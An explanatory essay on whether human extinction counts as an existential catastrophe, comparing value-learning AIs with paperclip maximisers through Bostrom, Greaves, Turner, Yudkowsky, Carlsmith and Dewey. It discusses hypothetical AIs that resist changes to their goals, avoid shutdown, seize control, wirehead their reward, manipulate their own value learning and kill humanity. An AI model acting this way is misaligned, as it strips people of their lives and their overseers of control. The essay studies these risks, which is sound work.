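# Human extinction as an existential risk for AIs with different goals: value learners and paperclip maximisers

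## What existential risk, value learners and paperclip maximisers are

An existential risk is a risk of an event that permanently destroys most of the future's potential value. Discussions of advanced artificial intelligence often focus on one such event, in which all humans die and a powerful AI keeps running. Humans would lose their lives and every future that they or their descendants could have had. The effect on the AI depends on its goal. A value learner, which learns what humans value in order to act on it, would lose the only people who could teach it more. Human extinction may not set back a paperclip maximiser, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, unless it still needs humans to run its factories.

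### Existential risk and human extinction

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) classified dangers by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would fare). He called a danger global if it affects all of humankind and its successors, and terminal if it kills its victims or harms them so severely that they can never have the life they hoped for. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and he formally defined it as one where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

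An existential catastrophe is the event itself, while an existential risk is the chance that it will happen. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the chance was not zero given the evidence at the time.

Human extinction and existential catastrophe can each occur without the other. Bostrom imagines a fundamentalist world government that halts progress for ever and uses surveillance or mind-control technology to make revolt impossible. Humanity survives, but loses most of what it could have become. The loss has to be permanent, so he does not count a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years as an existential disaster, because humanity could recover from that horror. An example of extinction without catastrophe is a future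 in which humanity spreads through the reachable universe, flourishes for an astronomically long time and dies out when the usable energy runs down. Bostrom declines to call this an existential risk, since humanity would have realised a good part of its potential. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also rejects the simple definition of existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. Her first objection starts from the fact that humanity will inevitably end anyway.

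*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) restates the idea as risks that "threaten the entire future of humanity". This does not quite match the earlier wording, "Earth-originating intelligent life". If a powerful AI built by humans outlived every human, intelligent life originating on Earth would not have ended, since the AI would come from Earth and would presumably be intelligent. Bostrom's 2002 classification is not entirely consistent on this point. It lists a badly programmed superintelligence that kills humankind among the "bangs", or sudden extinctions of intelligent life from Earth. But it lists a flawed superintelligence that takes over and carries out its faulty goals among the "shrieks", in which some successor to humanity arises but achieves only a sliver of what was possible and desirable. Rival definitions of existential catastrophe differ on whether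 the AI counts as a successor, among other points.

What counts as "desirable" depends on someone's values, as Bostrom acknowledged. He wrote that collective suicide would not be a disaster if it were better not to exist, and that his definition assumes it is not worse to be alive. An AI with other values could use the same definition with its own idea of what is desirable and get a different list of catastrophes.

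### Goals and intelligence

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that is unsure of the outcome scores each plan by multiplying the number for each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If one plan gives an even chance of 1,000 paperclips or none, and another gives 400 for certain, an agent that counts only paperclips takes the gamble, because it yields 500 paperclips on average.

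A utility function assigns numbers to states of the world. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* contrasts an agent that has one with the reinforcement learners of its day, whose only goal is to collect as much numerical reward as possible. A reinforcement learner might seize control of its reward signal, a failure that researchers call wireheading, and leave the world as it was. An agent with a utility function over paperclips gains nothing by writing a large number into its own memory, because doing so doesn't create any paperclips.

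An agent's final goal is what it wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it has only because it serves something else. Bostrom's early example of a machine disaster illustrates this difference. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing that person. Gaining computing power was an instrumental goal that served the final goal of solving the problem, and the final goal did not include keeping the person alive.

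The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal can go with high intelligence, so a very intelligent machine could have a stupid goal. Bostrom defended an early form of the thesis in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), arguing that a superintelligence might want only to serve humanity, only to serve one particular person, or only something arbitrary. He thought that such a machine could easily surpass humans at moral reasoning, in so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning, but that its designers would still determine what it cared about. Knowing what humans think is good would not by itself motivate the machine to bring it about.

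Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the thesis to the economist Bryan Caplan as "intelligence can be directed toward any compact goal", along with several claims he associated with it. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest too full of jargon to say whether he agreed. A philosopher would dispute one of the claims Caplan did not assess. If anyone who truly understands a moral truth is moved to act on it, then a sufficiently intelligent machine could not stay indifferent to human lives, assuming that moral truths exist and favour humans. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, acknowledges in a footnote that something like this is conceivable. Both sides are arguing about what is possible, and the thesis doesn't imply how likely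 real machines are to have any particular goal.

Bostrom also argued that an agent with a definite top goal will keep it. Such an agent judges every option by its current goal, including the option of changing that goal. If it wants X and expects there would be less X if it wanted Y instead, it has a reason not to make the change. He limited the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal and doubted that humans have one.

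### The paperclip maximiser

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined AI whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. It appears twice in Bostrom's 2003 paper. In one passage it is an example of an AI with an arbitrary goal, which would resist any attempt to change that goal. In the other, well-meaning programmers make a bad mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting superintelligence converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

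Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI risk, defines the agent's utility as the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. A paperclip that lasts ten seconds counts as much as ten paperclips that last one second each. Because the function is linear, the trillionth paperclip adds as much as the first, and no number of paperclips is ever enough. The agent can be an imperfect reasoner, as long as it prefers, among the actions whose consequences it has worked out, the one it expects to yield the most utility.

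No one is certain who first thought of the paperclip example. The earliest known public mention is in a March 2003 message to the Extropians mailing list, in which Yudkowsky refers in passing to an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that summer, but authors submit conference papers months ahead, so he may have written it before Yudkowsky sent that message. Yudkowsky believes he wrote an even earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. The LessWrong wiki entry has credited first Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and then Yudkowsky, for a message to the Extropians list.

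Bostrom and Yudkowsky also drew different morals from the paperclip maximiser. In Bostrom's version, humans give the machine the wrong goal, which researchers now call a failure of outer alignment. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a failure of inner alignment, in which humans aim for some other goal but the process that shapes the machine leaves it with one that looks random to them. Tiny molecular shapes, roughly like paperclips, happen to satisfy that goal using the least matter, which is why the wiki entry now calls them squiggles. The evidence for this reading is mostly Yudkowsky's own testimony from years later, as the March 2003 message mentions paperclips without describing how the machine came to have its goal.

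The difference hardly affects what the machine loses when humans die, because the finished agent has the same goal either way. It matters a good deal for prevention, because more careful instructions would have averted Bostrom's accident but not Yudkowsky's.

One contributor to Arbital explains that "paperclip maximizer" is shorthand for any AI whose goal differs from what humans want and, if pursued to the limit, would leave a world as worthless to them as one full of paperclips. The goal may even sound kind. LessWrong gives the examples of an AI that eliminates cancer by vaporising everyone who could get it, and one that measures happiness by counting smiles and so rearranges human faces into smiles.

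### The value learner

One response to these stories is to stop trying to specify the right goal by hand. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) explains that coding values directly into a machine is very hard and mistakes could have grave consequences, so several researchers have suggested that the machine should learn its values as it develops, somewhat as children do. A value learner is an AI that is uncertain what humans value, learns this from evidence about humans, and acts on its current estimate.

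Daniel Dewey proposed value learners in 2011 in *Learning What to Value*. According to LessWrong's *Value learning*, he began by arguing against plain reinforcement learning, because a machine that maximises reward will do so even when that conflicts with human values. Dewey's agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability of being right. As the forum discussion *Value learners and wireheading* explains, the agent updates these probabilities using everything it has observed and done, evaluates its possible futures, and picks the action with the highest expected utility across all of them. For example, an agent that assigns a high probability to a town wanting a new reservoir will lean towards building one. If the townspeople then march to save the valley that the reservoir would flood, the agent revises its estimate and may change its plan.

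Dewey's agent won't necessarily learn human values, because it can learn any utility function. Its designers have to specify what counts as evidence, so human choices affect what it learns only if the designers include them.

Bostrom had sketched a related idea in 2003, when he suggested asking a superintelligence to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time with better memories and more intelligence. His later book *Superintelligence* discusses value learning at length and imagines an AI whose goal is to realise the values written on a sheet of paper inside a sealed envelope. The AI has to infer what those values are. Its final goal is as fixed as a paperclip maximiser's, and only its beliefs about the envelope's contents change. The forum discussion could therefore mislead readers when it describes Dewey's agent as having a changeable value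 system.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell based a general proposal for AI on the same uncertainty. His machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out not knowing what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Behaviour may not be the only source of information about people's values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a person's values are connected, because people want many things for the sake of other things, and that a machine could therefore infer some of those values from others. Someone who values staying dry, for example, will probably value an umbrella. On this view, the common practice of combining all values into one utility function has hidden these connections and made learning look harder than it is. If that is right, a value learner could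 generalise to some extent to situations where it has never seen anyone choose.

### Three events

People who discuss extinction by AI often don't specify who dies out. The word can refer to three different events, and each has different implications for a value learner's goals than for a paperclip maximiser's.

*Humans die and the AI survives* in Bostrom's paperclip story. To last, the AI has to be self-sufficient, able to keep itself running and growing without human labour. What happens on Earth afterwards may still be interesting. The computer scientist Venkat Arun suggests that relentless paperclip production could lead to exploration, cooperation, conflict and perhaps even culture as side effects, with rogue machines living in the margins of the larger system as viruses live among cells. He is speculating from a biological analogy, and he still regards such a machine as plainly catastrophic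 for humanity.

*Humans survive and the AI does not.* Its operators might shut it down, or a rival might destroy it. Bostrom noted in 2003 that software can be copied at almost no cost once the hardware is available, so destroying one data centre need not destroy an AI. This outcome occurs only when no copy remains and no successor pursues the same goal. Most agents with a goal have an instrumental reason to avoid it, since they cannot pursue the goal once they are gone.

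*Humans and AIs are both gone.* A large enough asteroid could do this. So could an AI that killed everyone before it could keep itself running, then stopped when the power stations and spare parts people had left behind gave out. Of the three events, only this one ends Earth-originating intelligent life in the literal sense of Bostrom's definition. It leaves no AI to make paperclips or learn human values, and no people to learn them from.

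## Whose loss makes an event an existential catastrophe

Suppose a self-sufficient AI kills every human and then runs for billions of years. Whether that is an existential catastrophe depends on whose loss we measure. People take one of three standpoints, often without saying which.

From the human standpoint, the loss is humanity's. Eight billion people lose their lives, along with the things they hoped would outlast them, such as their families, languages and unfinished work. Someone can hold this view without a theory of what makes a universe good. They can also grant that the AI has a splendid existence without thinking that this makes up for the loss, just as the birth of a happier child to another family does not make up for the death of one's own. A reader of *Unpicking Extinction*, a survey of opinions on human extinction and AI successors, commented that it is hard to think of anyone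 who would murder you as a worthy successor. The same reader saw nothing bad in humanity gradually turning into something else, so the objection was to the killing, not to the end of *Homo sapiens*.

From the impartial standpoint, what counts is the loss of value, regardless of who would have enjoyed it. Greaves explains why human extinction would plausibly lower the expected value of the future far more than the extinction of any other species on Earth. Humans have an unusually high capacity for wellbeing. They are also the only species intelligent enough to have raised its own numbers and living standards through technology, and the only one with a realistic prospect of settling other planets. But a being need not be human to have these qualities, and if an AI had them, preferring humans merely because they are human would be a prejudice, like preferring people from one's own town.

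From an agent's own standpoint, the loss is what that agent could otherwise have achieved, given its goal. The agent might be a person, a government or a paperclip maximiser. This standpoint has the advantage of needing no moral premise. Predicting what an AI will protect, and what it will allow to happen, requires knowing what it stands to lose by its own measure.

### Actual losses and expected losses

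Greaves wrote her survey of definitions with the impartial standpoint in mind, but anyone measuring a loss faces the same choices. One option is to go by what actually happens, so that an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by how much would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This includes the value of animals' and other beings' lives insofar as humans affect them, but not the lives of aliens whom humans never meet.

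Nobody can be certain in advance whether an event will count as an existential catastrophe under this definition. Greaves imagines that someone helps a stranger across the road, which changes who is born later and leads, a century on, to a permanent totalitarian takeover. Under this definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. She finds this a little strange but probably harmless, because no one could have foreseen it and refusing to help might just as easily have led to disaster.

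The alternative is to go by what people can expect, given the evidence they have. Write C for the event in question, X for the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and EV for the expected value of the future. C is an existential catastrophe if

EV(now) − EV(if C) > α × [EV(now) − EV(if X)]

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. If the future has an expected value of 80 now and would have a value of 0 after immediate human extinction, an event has to push the expected value below 8 to qualify at the 90% threshold, or below 40 at the 50% threshold.

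Greaves interprets the "if" in this formula using counterfactual imaging, an operation that supposes an event happens while holding fixed everything the event does not cause. She describes a dictatorship that has taken over the world and that AI technology has made permanent, though only the inner circle knows it is permanent. Everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. If they learned the truth, they would expect a much worse future, so a definition based on updating on the news would count the discovery as an existential catastrophe. Greaves would rather say that the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery only evidence of it. Under imaging, supposing the discovery doesn't change the probability that the dictatorship is permanent, because the discovery doesn't cause the permanence. The same reasoning would apply if people discovered that an AI had put itself beyond their control years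 earlier.

The formula also has to cover human extinction, which leaves no human to revise an estimate. Greaves's comparison works in that case because it uses the evidence available before the event to estimate what the future would be worth if the event happened.

Most writers refer to lost potential instead, including Bostrom in his definition and the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The obvious way to measure potential is by the best future that remains possible. Greaves tests this with another dictatorship, which people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing and which will otherwise last until humanity dies out. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the dictatorship is worth 1, and the expected value of the future before the takeover was 80. The takeover reduces the expected value to 0.01 ×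 100 + 0.99 × 1, or about 2, but the best future that remains possible is still worth 100.

| How one measures the loss | The regime lasts | People soon overthrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Value actually lost | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Expected value lost at the takeover | Catastrophe | Catastrophe, then an equally great stroke of good fortune |
| Best possible future lost at the takeover | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |

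Greaves thinks the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe despite the small chance of escape, and concludes that "potential", properly understood, just means expected value. That seems right for AI too. If an AI seized control and humans had a 1% chance of taking it back, it would be perverse to say that no existential catastrophe had happened yet.

A definition based on expected value alone would include some events that few people think of as existential catastrophes. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. They then die without descendants, and life returns to normal. The loss could be as large as that from premature human extinction, though it would be over by 2200. She therefore adds a condition of permanence to her preferred definition, so that it covers only events that reduce value throughout the future.

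### Attainable utility and the Pebblehoarders

In *Reframing Impact* (2019), a series of posts, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that an event matters to an agent to the extent that it changes how well the agent can achieve its goals. This gives a way to measure losses from the agent's own standpoint. Even an enormous physical change may not matter to an agent. For example, no human would be worse off if something rearranged stars that no one could ever reach.

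The quantity that changes is attainable utility, the most utility that an agent can expect to achieve from where it now stands. In symbols,

V(s) = max_π E[U | s, π]

Here s is the current state of the world, π is a plan the agent could follow, and U is its utility function. An event that takes the world from s to s′ is existential for the agent if V(s′) is only a small fraction of V(s) and the loss is permanent.

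V already takes repairs into account. Suppose an agent can expect to make 1,000 paperclips, and a fire destroys half its wire. If it can replace the wire by giving up ten paperclips, V falls to 990 rather than 500. V also weights lucky outcomes by their probability, just as expected value included the 1% chance of overthrowing the dictatorship.

"Most of V" makes sense only if V has a zero point. Adding 1,000 to the utility of every outcome would not change the agent's choices, but it would turn a 90% loss (from 100 to 10) into a loss of about 8% (from 1,100 to 1,010). Greaves avoids this problem for humanity by setting the zero at immediate human extinction. For a paperclip maximiser, the natural zero is a universe without paperclips.

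V also depends on the assumption that the agent will follow its best plan, which is more realistic for a maximiser than for humanity. Greaves considers measuring humanity's potential similarly, by what people could expect if they acted as well as possible, but rejects the idea. Many catastrophes, including permanent dictatorships, worry people because they don't expect humanity to act nearly that well.

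Turner illustrates the measure with the Pebblehoarders, simple robots on the planet Pebblia who value collections of pebbles. Suppose all the pebbles turn into blocks of obsidian, which Pebblehoarders consider worthless. A human would find this puzzling at most, but a Pebblehoarder has lost everything that matters to it, unless its civilisation can find or make new pebbles. A Pebblehoarder that doesn't know how to make more may despair even if others could make them, so the strength of its despair is a poor guide to whether the loss is permanent.

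Then news arrives that humans are being tortured on a distant planet called Iniron. People on Earth feel an urge to help. A Pebblehoarder does not care, because no pebbles are at stake. Even if it were on Iniron, it would only wonder how events there might affect its own concerns.

Finally, an asteroid hits Earth. This is ruinous for the people and any Pebblehoarders there, who can't hoard pebbles if they are killed. On Pebblia, a human would grieve for Earth, but a Pebblehoarder would not mind. Turner calls the obsidian's effect value impact, because it matters only to agents with certain goals. He calls the asteroid's effect objective impact, because it matters to agents in its path almost whatever their goals, though not necessarily to agents elsewhere.

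Not every agent in the asteroid's path loses something. An agent that considers every outcome equally good loses nothing, and one that wanted a crater gets what it wanted. A Pebblehoarder's reaction to distant events also depends on exactly what it values. One that wants as many pebble collections as possible to exist will regret the destruction of a stranger's collection, but one that wants only to own pebbles won't.

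An AI takeover can destroy human prospects without being a disaster for everyone. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (2020), Turner calls an event a catastrophe for an agent if it destroys that agent's ability to get what it wants. When a paperclip maximiser takes over the world, humans and trout lose that ability, while the AI becomes better able to get what it wants. The AI takes control only because control helps it make paperclips. Turner conjectures that goals different from human ones tend to make catastrophe the best policy, because control helps an agent achieve them. He allows for exceptions, such as a goal best achieved by doing nothing.

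### If the AI that remains has a good life

If the AI that outlives humanity leads a valuable existence, whether human extinction is an existential catastrophe depends on whether it is judged from the human or the impartial standpoint. *Unpicking Extinction* summarises the work of the philosopher Émile Torres, who separates the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be terrible if it involved suffering and early deaths. Torres classifies ethical views by what they also imply about the condition of being extinct.

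On equivalence views, human extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. If an AI killed everyone, this would be the worst possible massacre, because no other could have more human victims, but the absence of humans afterwards would not make it worse. If the AI instead persuaded everyone, by honest argument, not to have children, and the last people died old and content, nothing bad would have happened. Torres holds a view of this kind, with some qualifications.

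Further-loss views add the loss of everything that would have come later. The British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war removes all future generations. Some people who hold further-loss views also count the loss of art, or of a science left unfinished. For them, even the gentle, childless ending would be an enormous loss.

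Pro-extinctionists think the absence of humans would be better than their continued existence, because of the suffering in human lives or the harm humans do to other species. The philosopher David Benatar is a well-known example. Most pro-extinctionists still condemn killing anyone to bring human extinction about.

Only further-loss views make human extinction catastrophic because of the future it removes. Greaves's definitions depend on such a view because they treat an event as an existential catastrophe if it is nearly as bad as premature human extinction. She acknowledges that someone who does not think human extinction is enormously bad would need another benchmark, and might still regard a permanent world tyranny as a catastrophe.

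On an equivalence view, the AI's good life afterwards doesn't make the killing any less bad. On a further-loss view it might matter a great deal, because the AI could supply some of the value that humans would otherwise have created. The argument is simplest for an impartial welfarist, who holds that only wellbeing matters and that everyone's counts equally. If the AI, or the beings it creates, enjoyed as much wellbeing as humanity would have, the total would be almost the same. Eight billion deaths would still be horrific, but the loss would be small compared with the value of a civilisation that lasted for billions of years.

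Greaves writes that the replacement of humans by AI need not be a catastrophe from the impartial standpoint, as long as the AI has the intelligence and sentience (the capacity to feel) that made humans special. Even an AI that felt nothing might be an acceptable replacement if it went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. Her best definition of existential catastrophe based on extinction alone is therefore the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Bostrom's definition omits "sentient", so a paperclip maximiser that felt nothing could count as a survivor under his wording but not under hers.

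If the AI that replaces humanity has a future of middling value, whether the event is an existential catastrophe depends on the threshold α. Suppose humanity's future was worth 100 and the AI that killed everyone has a future worth 30. The loss is 70%, which is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. If the AI's future is worth 60, the loss is 40%, which is not an existential catastrophe at either threshold, even though the AI has murdered every human. Someone who takes the human standpoint would see this as a reason not to rely on the impartial measure alone.

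Some impartial welfarists argue that a valuable successor is also likely. Humans, they point out, have driven many species to extinction without endangering the long-run value of the future, so a more capable AI might do the same to humans. The analogy is weak because humans can certainly feel, and no one knows whether an AI could. Bostrom has described a possible society that builds complex structures and advanced technology but contains no being that is conscious or whose welfare matters morally.

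Supporters of effective accelerationism, an online movement that favours rapid technological growth, answer this worry by saying they expect unconscious forms of intelligence to lose out to conscious ones because of a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage. *Unpicking Extinction*, which surveys this view, finds the argument too weak to rely on and adds that rival AIs might waste resources fighting one another.

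Uncertainty of this kind gives even an impartial judge a reason to keep humans alive. Human extinction is irreversible, whereas surviving humans can create a worthy successor later, once they know more about what makes a life valuable and which machines can have such a life. Bostrom calls this preserving option value. The argument is strongest when waiting is safe, but *Unpicking Extinction* notes that avoiding some existential risks may require powerful new technology, and that humanity might eventually have to accept the risks of advanced AI.

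### Whether value is fragile

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* is much more pessimistic about what a successor would be like. He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He is not attached to human bodies. He says he would be glad of a galactic civilisation full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand, but he claims that such a civilisation will not arise by default.

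The essay supports this with examples of minds that each lack one part of human value. A mind that shared almost all human values except the dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might want the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend without wanting to do either. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so no one would enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is not sure this is possible.

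Yudkowsky argues that a mind can be highly intelligent without ever getting bored. He draws on the trade-off between exploration (looking for better options) and exploitation (using the best one found so far). An efficient maximiser explores only while the search is likely to be worthwhile, then repeats the best option indefinitely. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity that evolution happened to give humans.

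He gives a similar answer to people who say humans should stop imposing their provincial values on the future. The wish for a diverse and surprising universe is itself a human value, and a paperclip maximiser does not share it. Someone who gives up all influence over the future to be open-minded will probably not get the alien wonders they imagined, because nothing will be working to produce them.

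The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, looks for a formal argument behind this view. The closest he finds is extremal Goodhart, a variant of the principle that a measure stops being reliable when people aim at it. A slightly wrong utility function mostly agrees with the right one about ordinary outcomes, so an outcome that scores well on one usually scores well on the other. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger space, and the two functions may stop agreeing about the strange outcomes at its edges. The outcome that scores highest on the slightly wrong function would then be no better, by the right one, than a random arrangement of matter, and most of those are worthless.

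Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, since it needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who observed that Yudkowsky's examples involve quite specific kinds of slight difference. Each deletes a whole component of value, such as novelty or consciousness. A mind that had every component but weighted them a little differently might do much better.

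Carlsmith's deeper doubt is that the argument proves too much, because it applies to humans as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with blissful illusions, and by Yudkowsky's standard their values would destroy almost everything of worth. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree on most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. If small differences in values are fatal, most people are paperclip maximisers to one another. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you should distrust even your future self, because your values might shift slightly after you read a book.

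One could avoid this conclusion by supposing that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that no one has yet defended. He expects that a great many people, if put in charge of the future, would do far better than paperclips. But if the future can be good despite the differences between humans, it may also be good despite the differences between humans and some AIs, and the fragility argument would need much more detail to identify which ones.

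He also suggests that much of the danger depends on the assumption that a single agent has total power. Humans with different values can live together partly because no one has enough power to impose their own on everyone else. But having several powerful AIs would not be enough to solve the problem. A world shared by staple maximisers and thumbtack maximisers may contain no humans and nothing that humans value.

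*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, questions whether futures divide into excellent ones and nearly worthless ones. It considers three reasons to think they do and finds each inadequate: any surviving civilisation will converge on a near-ideal form, there is an upper limit to how good a future can be, and the best uses of resources are vastly better than all others. Different groups might also divide the universe's resources, which would leave the future's overall value somewhere in between.

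If that is right, focusing only on existential catastrophe can lead to worse choices. The paper imagines a strong world government that would cut the risk of human extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but whose authoritarian rule would make every later period 5% less valuable. If a good future is worth 100 and human extinction 0, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, so the government is the worse choice even though it eliminates the existential risk. By the same reasoning, an impartial judge should care whether an AI's future is worth 30 or 60, whichever side of the threshold it falls on.

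The argument from the fragility of value is therefore hardly needed against a paperclip maximiser, whose goal leaves out everything humans value rather than getting those values slightly wrong. It is much less secure against an AI that has most human values in roughly the right proportions. Turner accepts that human values are complicated and fragile, but argues that what humans can attain is much less delicate, because people who still have time, energy and control can usually build something good again. If he is right, the greatest danger is that humans lose control to something with the wrong goals.

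### What "AI is an existential risk" normally means

In academic writing, "existential risk" normally assumes the impartial standpoint. Bostrom recommended minimising existential risk as a rule of thumb for people "pursuing the impartial good", and Greaves reads "humanity" in definitions of the term as short for intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. In everyday speech, the phrase more often means that AI might kill us all, which is the human standpoint. The two meanings rarely conflict in practice, because people who give this warning usually have in mind an AI that would create a future worthless from either standpoint. But they can conflict even if humans survive. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an AI that takes over and keeps some humans alive, as humans conserve giant pandas, but creates a future of almost no value, which is an existential catastrophe in the academic sense.

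Hardly anyone uses the phrase "existential catastrophe" from the AI's own standpoint. A paperclip maximiser could correctly judge that its destruction would remove most of its attainable utility. A human can accept this fact about its goal and options without having any moral reason to regret the loss.

Turner's work shows why there could be no general rule that others should care about any agent's losses. Any event is a catastrophe according to some possible utility function. He imagines an agent that finds value only in universes where no one has ever tied a shoe. If an agent's losses mattered morally just because the agent valued what was lost, tying a shoe could be a grave wrong. For every possible agent that wants more paperclips, there is one that wants fewer, and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

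The maximiser might matter morally for another reason. If it could suffer, an impartial judge would have to count its suffering in the same way as anyone else's. Some philosophers think wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. On their view, if the maximiser can have wellbeing at all, it might be worse off whenever there are fewer paperclips. But the judge would count how badly its life went and give no weight to the paperclips themselves. Losing a trillion paperclips might harm it no more than losing a thousand harms another maximiser with smaller prospects, and the judge would weigh that harm against the lives of eight billion people.

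## Why a value learner cannot recover from human extinction

A value learner's goal is to realise human values. If humans died out, the AI would lose the people it was trying to benefit, and it could no longer learn from them what they wanted. How it weighs that loss depends on the rule it uses to choose actions.

### How Dewey's agent chooses

Daniel Dewey's agent, as LessWrong describes it, judges each action by a whole pool of candidate utility functions. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses

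a* = argmax_a Σ_h P(h | e, a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

Here a is an action the agent could take, and argmax_a selects the action that makes the expression to its right largest. The evidence e is everything the agent has done and observed so far. Each h is a possible complete history, from the agent's first observation to its last, and P(h | e, a) is the probability of that history given e and action a. U is one candidate from the pool, U(h) is the number it assigns to the history, and P(U | h) is the probability that it is the right candidate, given everything that happens in the history. The two Σ signs sum over all histories and all candidates.

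Suppose an AI is unsure whether a town wants a reservoir and considers only two candidate utility functions. One assigns 10 to building the reservoir, and the other assigns −20 because it places value on the valley. Both assign 0 to leaving the valley alone. If the AI is 70% confident in the first, building at once has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so it would build. But if it can hold a public meeting first and the townspeople answer truthfully, the expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because it will build only if they want the reservoir.

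The meeting looks worthwhile because the formula uses P(U | h), the beliefs that the evidence in each future would support, rather than the agent's current beliefs. An AI that scored every future by its current beliefs would still expect a 70% chance of building, but would value the reservoir at only 1 whatever the townspeople said. It would skip the meeting, because 0.7 is less than the value of building at once. *Value learners and wireheading* makes the same point about a drone delivering a sandwich, which behaves sensibly only if it judges actions by the utility function it will have afterwards.

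Armstrong warns more generally that an agent learning values already has some, which may make it unwilling to learn new ones or lead it to manipulate the learning process. He finds a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, as Dewey's agent does, but adds that this may be too restrictive.

The formula also doesn't specify where P(U | h) comes from, which is a large gap. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe Dewey's proposal, along with Bostrom's, as "speculative or vague". If the designers made the agent learn its values from the weather, for example, human extinction would not stop it from learning them. The argument that follows therefore applies only to an AI that learns from humans what humans value.

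### Human survival as part of the goal

A value learner has a final reason to keep humans alive, because their survival is part of what it is trying to achieve. That reason comes from the candidate utility functions, not from an explicit term in the formula, since a history in which all humans die has very low utility under nearly every plausible account of what humans value.

The AI can reject a plan that ends humanity without knowing which account of human values is correct. Suppose it assigns 99% probability to accounts under which the plan has a utility of 0 because it ends humanity, and 1% to accounts under which the plan has a utility of 100. The plan's expected utility is 1, and almost any alternative would be better, even if the AI could learn nothing more.

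Roger Dearnaley, a contributor to LessWrong, derives the low rating from biology in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024). The essay sets out a 23-step argument, written in the first person, to persuade a future AI whose goals are roughly right to study humans and correct the remaining errors in its goals. He calls the range of starting points from which this would work a basin of attraction, because an AI starting anywhere in it should end up in the same place, as rain falling anywhere in a river basin reaches the same river.

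In the twelfth step, the AI reasons that its creators evolved. Evolution left them with behaviour that tends to keep their genes in existence, so the AI can predict, before learning anything else about them, that they would rate their own permanent extinction as extremely undesirable. It should therefore avoid being an extinction risk to them, whatever else it has to give up. Dearnaley has the AI write itself a note in capital letters not to risk killing all the humans. A later step extends the caution to indirect risks. For example, a powerful AI that helps one country might upset the balance between nuclear powers and set off a war that kills most or all people.

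The evolutionary premise is weaker than the conclusion. Natural selection has given people strong feelings about their own and their children's lives, but not necessarily about *Homo sapiens*. However, an event that kills everyone would kill them and their children, so even people who don't care about the species would consider it terrible. The conclusion is less certain if humans go extinct without being killed. An AI that gave some weight to Torres's equivalence views would consider extinction much less bad if people chose to stop having children than if they were all killed.

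Dearnaley's argument also depends on the AI caring about what it was made for. He defines the purpose of a made object as whatever its maker intended, or would have intended with more knowledge, and concludes that an AI ought to serve its makers' wishes. A paperclip maximiser could agree that serving those wishes was its purpose in this sense and still go on making paperclips. Dearnaley accepts that an AI with no interest in what humans want is outside the basin of attraction. A value learner that works as intended is inside it, because its goal is already to realise human values.

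A value learner may not work as intended. Soares warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, and that formal specifications could match human intentions poorly. If none of the utility functions in the designers' pool gave weight to anyone's wish to live, the value learner would have no final reason to prevent human extinction.

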